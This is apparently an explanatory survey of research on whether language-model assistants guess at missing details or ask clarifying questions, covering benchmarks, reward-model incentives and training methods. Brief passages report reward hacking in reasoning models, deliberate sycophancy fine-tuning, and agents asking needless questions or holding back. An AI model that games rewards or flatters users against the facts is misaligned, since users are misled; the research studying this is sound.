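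Badly calibrated uncertainty weakens the protection further. The variance penalty depends on the square of the standard deviation, so if the ensemble's estimate is half the true standard deviation, the penalty is only a quarter of what it should be. For the unusual draft, the deduction would be 0.5 instead of 2, and the draft would win with a score of 6.5. If the estimate were twice the true figure, the deduction would be 8, enough to reject almost any new answer. A developer can correct for the error by adjusting $k$ if it is the same everywhere, but not if the ensemble is overconfident about some kinds of answers and underconfident about others.

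Caution at one stage of training can also cause problems later. Developers often train an assistant on a fixed set of comparisons first and then on its own answers. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) found that more conservative training on fixed data led to more reward hacking in reasoning models once they trained on their own answers. Developers may expect the reverse, that an assistant that stays close to its starting model in the first stage will be safer in the second.

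## Do language-model assistants settle on one interpretation too early?

When a request leaves something out, language-model assistants usually guess what is missing instead of asking. In tests, a wrong guess often keeps distorting later answers even after the user supplies the real details. Telling assistants to ask more questions helps them find out what users want, but it also leads them to ask many unnecessary ones.

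### The same task, whole or in pieces

Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, gave 15 language models the same tasks either in a single message or one piece at a time from a second language model playing the user. One maths problem concerns Jay, who makes 20 snowballs an hour, loses 2 to melting every 15 minutes and needs 60. In the piecemeal version, the simulated user first asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for a snowball fight, then gives the numbers in later messages.

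The 600 requests covered Python code, database queries, calls to software tools, maths, captions for tables and summaries of about twenty documents. Each ran ten times per model in each setting, and nobody warned the models that details were missing. Average performance was 39% lower when requests arrived in pieces, and every model did worse on every task. The wording of the pieces explains little of this, because models that received all the pieces as a list in one message kept 95% of their original performance.

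The models could often still do the task, but not reliably. A model's 90th-percentile score on a request fell by only 16% on average, while the gap between that score and its 10th-percentile score more than doubled, to about 50 points. The gap was still about 30 points when Laban and Hayashi set two models to generate text with as little randomness as possible. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before replying, did no better than the others. Their replies were a third longer, and longer replies tended to contain more assumptions.

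Early answers went with low scores. In the code and maths tasks, the average score depended on when the model first attempted a full answer:

| First full answer | Average score |
|---|---|
| In the first fifth of the conversation | 30.9 |
| In the second fifth | 40.5 |
| In the third fifth | 51.7 |
| In the fourth fifth | 60.4 |
| In the last fifth | 64.4 |

In the other four tasks, the models mostly tried to answer straight away, so there was nothing to compare. Part of the pattern in the table may also be an artefact, because a conversation ended as soon as the model answered correctly. If the fifths refer to the conversation's actual length, a correct first answer always counts as late.

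A second experiment gives better evidence that early guesses do lasting harm. After giving the request in pieces, the simulated user restated all of it in one final message. GPT-4o's score on four of the tasks rose from 59.1 to 76.6, but it scored 90.9 when it received the same list of details without the earlier conversation. Both cases gave the model the same information, so the remaining 14-point gap probably comes from the earlier exchange, including the model's own wrong answers. The gap was 18 points for the smaller GPT-4o mini. Lin and colleagues found something similar with the memo, where the rejected reading still affected the draft after the user's correction.

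The simulated users were unusually passive, however. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026), a reply to this experiment, points out that they let wrong assumptions pass without comment. It attributes the drop in performance to a mismatch between what users mean and how models read them, not to a lack of ability, and recovers much of the loss by rewriting the user's messages before the model sees them. A real user who saw an answer based on invented numbers would probably object sooner. But Laban and Hayashi think real losses are likely to be larger, because their simulated users always supplied every detail in the end and never went off topic.

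The problem has shrunk only slightly in newer models. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, Laban's team repeated the test on models from GPT-5 onward and found that the loss in accuracy had shrunk from 39% to 33%. Models improved most on Python tasks, where some lost only 10–20%.

### Agents that could have asked

The models in those conversations could ask questions, but their instructions didn't encourage it. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested how much encouragement coding agents need to ask questions. The researchers took users' detailed reports of 500 software problems and had GPT-4o shorten each one until important details were missing. An agent could question a simulated user who had the full report.

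When the instructions made asking compulsory, it helped every model. Claude Sonnet 4 solved 89% as many problems as it did with the full reports, and Llama 3.1 70B solved 54% as many. Without such instructions the agents almost never asked. The researchers then gave each agent a mixture of full and shortened reports and varied how strongly they encouraged questions. A question is "missed" if the agent had a shortened report and did not ask, and "needless" if it had a full report and asked anyway:

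| Model | Instruction | Missed | Needless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | You can ask if anything is unclear | 44% | 8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Asking is critical to success | 18% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | You can ask if anything is unclear | 81% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | Check that you have everything first | 9% | 24% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | Asking is critical to success | 10% | 36% |
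| Llama 3.1 70B | You can ask if anything is unclear | 57% | 46% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Asking is critical to success | 6% | 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | Any of the three | 100% | 0% |

Stronger encouragement made Llama ask questions about nearly every report, including complete ones. Only Claude Sonnet 4 reduced both unnecessary questions and failures to ask when information was missing. The shortened reports were easy to recognise because they contained less code and fewer error messages than real vague reports tend to. The agents might therefore do worse at spotting gaps in practice.

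Newer models still gain a great deal from asking. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) contains 100 tasks built from real freelance software jobs that each paid at least $4,000. The agent starts from an incomplete request, can ask a simulated client any number of questions, and then writes the software without further help. GPT-5.6 Luna delivered working software for 6% of the tasks without asking, 49% after asking and 75% when it had the complete requirements from the start. For GLM-5.3 Flash the figures were 5%, 39% and 71%. The best of the nine models, GPT-6 Astra, reached 67% after asking. However, all the agents were told to clarify critical details, so the test measures how well they ask and not whether they would ask unprompted.

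*iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language-model agents settle on one interpretation of a request too early. The agents operate a simulated iPhone for a fictional user and can read a log of 3,051 of the user's past actions on it. A typical request is to book the user's usual restaurant for tomorrow. The agent can work out which restaurant from past bookings, but only the user knows the time and the number of guests. Across 130 tasks, seven agents asked for between 11% and 44% of the details that only the user could supply. The best agent, Claude Opus 5, carried out 92% of the required operations, such as making a booking, but got everything right for the user in only 48% of tasks.

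Ning and colleagues read through failed attempts by two of the agents and found two ways that agents failed to ask a question when they should have. Sometimes the agent noticed that a detail was open and guessed anyway. Qwen3.8-27B, for example, often considered asking in its written reasoning and then decided against it. In other cases the agent never noticed that there was a choice. One agent had to book a round trip without being told the dates, and it accepted the dates that the app had filled in. Better calibration could help with the first kind of mistake but not the second, because an agent that never considers another date has no probability to correct, like a learner whose hypotheses leave out the true one.

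Giving the agents more evidence about the user's habits made them ask less, even about things they could not infer from those habits. Qwen3.8-27B asked for 34% of the details that only the user knew when it had no history, and 21% when it had the full log. When the user's preferred option was unavailable, agents asked 2.3 times as many questions as usual. They seem to respond more readily to visible obstacles than to gaps in what they know.

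However, agents fail more often while acting on what users told them than because users left something out. *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on 74 computer tasks that simulated users of different ages and backgrounds requested in their own words. The models met 69% of the requirements with the original instructions but only 44% with the simulated users' wording. Of the 1,230 cases that lost points, 17% lost them purely because the user had never mentioned something. In 60%, the agent acted on what the user had said and still got it wrong. Another 11% were not really failures, because the user had asked the agent to stop for a review and the automatic check expected a finished task.

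### Why training favours a guess

The likeliest explanation for the guessing is that developers train assistants on judgments of single replies. Take the memo for tomorrow's review again, and suppose that 70% of such memos are for boards. An annotator sees a finished board memo next to a reply that only asks which review the user means, and marks the better one. If the memo fits what the annotator has in mind, it wins 90% of the time. If it does not fit, it might still win 40% of the time, because it at least looks like finished work. The memo then wins

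$$0.7 \times 0.9 + 0.3 \times 0.4 = 0.75$$

of all comparisons. A reward model fitted to these marks gives the memo a score about 1.1 higher than the question, and training makes the assistant more likely to write memos without asking.

The annotator compares responses without seeing what happens next. Suppose a memo that fits is worth 10 to the user, one that does not fit is worth 0, and answering a question lowers the value by 1. If the user takes whatever memo the assistant first writes, and a guess fits 70% of the time, guessing is worth 7 on average. Asking is worth 9 if the answer leads to a memo that fits. The comparisons therefore reward guessing, even though asking is better for the user.

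If the user can send a wrong memo back, the result depends on how well the assistant recovers. Suppose a correction lowers the payoff by 2. If the assistant then writes a perfect memo, guessing has an expected payoff of $0.7 \times 10 + 0.3 \times 8 = 9.4$, slightly better than asking. But if traces of the first draft remain and the second is worth only 6 before the deduction, the expected payoff of guessing falls to 8.2. Asking is better whenever the rewritten memo would be worth less than about 8.7. Much of the case for asking first therefore rests on the trouble models have recovering from their own wrong answers.

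Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026), in *Found in Conversation*, also blame training that rewards the next reply, and Laidlaw and colleagues made the same argument about assistants that never ask or hedge. This explanation is plausible, but none of the tests above isolates the effect of training, because they compare finished models that differ in many other ways. A direct test would train two otherwise identical models, one on single replies and the other on whole conversations.

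### Does training for approval damage calibration?

If annotators also reward confident agreement, training might make a model's confidence less trustworthy in general. Sahoo (2026) tried to produce this effect deliberately in *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, where sycophancy means a tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. Sahoo trained the model Qwen3-8B with a reward of +1 for agreeing with a planted wrong answer, −1 for contradicting it and +0.2 for hedging, plus up to 0.5 for words that express certainty. Sahoo then compared the result with the model before this training and with a copy trained on 3,000 trivia questions with correct answers.

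All three models then answered 1,000 multiple-choice exam questions. The expected calibration error was 0.097 for the original model, 0.099 for the trivia version and 0.103 for the sycophantic one. The 0.006 difference between the original and sycophantic models could easily be chance ($p = 0.38$), so the experiment did not find the collapse described in the paper's title. Sahoo then adjusted each model's probabilities using 200 questions with known answers and tested them on the other 800. The errors fell to 0.060, 0.037 and 0.042 respectively, which left the sycophantic model better calibrated than the original.

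The training may have been too weak. It lasted only 750 steps, and before it began, the model corrected the planted answer in two of three sampled cases. Even a clear result would have been hard to interpret, because the extra reward for confident-sounding words could have caused it without any sycophancy. The exam questions also measure confidence about facts, and a model that is well calibrated about historical dates may still be poorly calibrated about what a user means. Sahoo cites earlier studies in which models trained on human feedback were less well calibrated than the models they started from, so the worry remains reasonable, but this experiment adds little evidence for it.

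### Needless questions

An assistant can also waste the user's time. Even though the phone agents asked too little, between 23% and 40% of their requests for information were unnecessary or repeated. Ning and colleagues then made two agents go through the task and the log before starting, list what was unclear and ask about it:

| | Claude Sonnet 5, as usual | Claude Sonnet 5, asking first | Qwen3.8-27B, as usual | Qwen3.8-27B, asking first |
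|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks fully right | 39% | 54% | 26% | 35% |
| Necessary details requested | 26% | 85% | 21% | 69% |
| Requests that were needless | 40% | 58% | 29% | 39% |

Whether this is an improvement depends on how much users mind being asked questions. Based on the published rates, Claude Sonnet 5 made about 1.4 more requests per task and got about 15 more tasks right per hundred, or roughly ten extra requests for each extra success. The figure for Qwen3.8-27B is about eight. Many people would answer ten quick questions to avoid booking a flight on the wrong day, but not to avoid a poor choice of film.

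Asking questions at random does not help. In the tests with different personas, Li and colleagues found that only 24% of 609 questions were about a requirement the user had left out. When they forced GPT-6 Astra to ask at least one question before acting, the share of requirements met went from 43.4% to 42.1% on the personas' requests. On tasks where the agent had to take an action and already had the full original instruction, it fell from 58% to 47%, because the simulated user replied with conditions that the instruction did not include. An agent that followed those conditions may have served the user well and still lost points, so the drop may overstate the harm. It does show that asking about a complete request can change the task.

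A good question is one that the user can answer and the assistant cannot answer alone. In coding tests by Vijayvargiya and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4 read the code first and then asked roughly four questions per problem. Qwen 3 Coder asked six, including some it could have answered from the code, and gained hardly any more information. When users told Qwen which files to change, it often searched for them anyway. DeepSeek-V2 asked about implementation details that users often did not know.

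A clarifying question can also make the user too confident. In an experiment, *Is That Clear?* (2026) found that human participants felt better understood when the assistant had asked them clarifying questions. They also spent less time checking its response and were more willing to use it unchanged. When the response broke one of their requirements, they were more likely to leave the mistake in if the assistant had asked about that requirement. Someone who has just told an assistant that the memo is for a postmortem may assume the memo contains what a postmortem needs. An assistant that asks a question and then mishandles the answer could therefore do more harm than one that guesses openly and leaves the user alert to mistakes.

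### Teaching an assistant when to ask

Developers have written rules to balance the two mistakes. In its Model Spec of May 2024, OpenAI told its models to ask when a request is materially unclear, but to avoid questions when a wrong assumption would do little harm. In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, Anthropic warned against reading instructions too literally or too liberally. For long tasks, it suggested that Claude look for ways to avoid waiting, such as asking a question and working on something else in the meantime. These rules are consistent with the earlier calculation of when a question is worth asking. The results on phones and computers suggest that writing such a rule is much easier than getting a model to apply it.

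An assistant can choose questions by expected information gain, which is how much it expects the answer to change its beliefs. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) applied this idea to customer-service tasks for airlines and shops. Allowing a moderate number of questions raised the average success rate from about 15% to over 21%. Allowing more did not raise it further and sometimes lowered it, apparently because redundant exchanges cluttered the conversation and distracted the agent.

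Information gain, unlike the value of information, ignores what the answer is for. If the assistant is 76% sure that the memo is for a postmortem, asking which review the user means gains 0.80 bits. If it has no idea whether the user wants British or American spelling, asking gains a full bit. An assistant that chose questions by information gain would ask about spelling first, although the wrong spelling hardly matters and the wrong kind of memo could be useless.

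*CLEAT* (2026) therefore trains agents to judge how useful a question would be. The trained agent asked for clarification on 85.6% of vague instructions and chose correctly between asking and answering on 83.95% of all instructions, vague and clear. Because the overall figure is lower, the agent must have asked needlessly about more than 16% of the clear instructions. It still had the highest overall accuracy of the methods compared.

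*Asking What Matters* (2026) sorted the information missing from 112 vague software problem reports into six kinds. The most common kind was missing from 65% of the reports, details of how to build the solution from 37%, and the software version from only 3%. *RealSWE* (2026) recommends that users say what the program should do when they report a bug, and why they want a feature when they request one. If either is missing, it is a good first thing for an agent to ask about, unless the code already contains the answer.

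Another approach is to train on the whole conversation instead of the next reply. This is hard to do directly because, when the only reward comes at the end of a long exchange, it is difficult to tell which of the many replies deserves the credit. Chen and colleagues get around this by relying on the model's existing ability to handle complete requests. They first train it on conversations in which the assistant holds back or asks for specific details until it has enough to answer. This stops the guessing but makes the model hold back even when it has everything it needs.

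In the second stage, one copy of the model gets all the details in a single message and another gets them through a conversation that it conducts itself. Training then brings the second copy's predictions for each word of the final answer closer to the first copy's:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} D_{JS}\big(p_t^{\text{whole}} \,\|\, p_t^{\text{pieces}}\big)$$

Here $n$ is the length of the answer, and $D_{JS}$ is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence of the two predictions from their midpoint. Because both copies have the same information by the end, any difference between their predictions must come from how that information arrived. Five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters learned from school maths problems this way. On new problems given in pieces, they reached 92–100% of their original scores on whole problems and used up to a third fewer words and symbols.

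This is the strongest evidence so far that models can learn to wait without losing the ability to answer, but it comes from small models and simulated users who always supply every detail eventually. Many real users never do, so an assistant that has learned to expect another message might wait for details the user won't send.

AssistanceZero, the Minecraft assistant that Laidlaw and colleagues trained as a player in an assistance game, deals with uncertainty by planning. It extends AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go by searching through possible moves. A neural network predicts what the person will do next and which blocks are likely to belong in the house they are building, and the search uses both predictions to choose a move. The assistant can therefore place a block that fits most of the houses the person might want and leave doubtful blocks until it has watched longer. It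 did better than assistants trained by imitation, the usual first step in fine-tuning language models, and assistants trained by ordinary reinforcement learning without the search.

AssistanceZero asked players no questions and learned only from what they built and removed. This works in Minecraft because removing a misplaced block takes one action, so a cautious guess is almost as good as a question. A language-model assistant would also need to predict how the user will react to a draft, and it would have to do so before the user has seen anything if it is sending an email it cannot take back.
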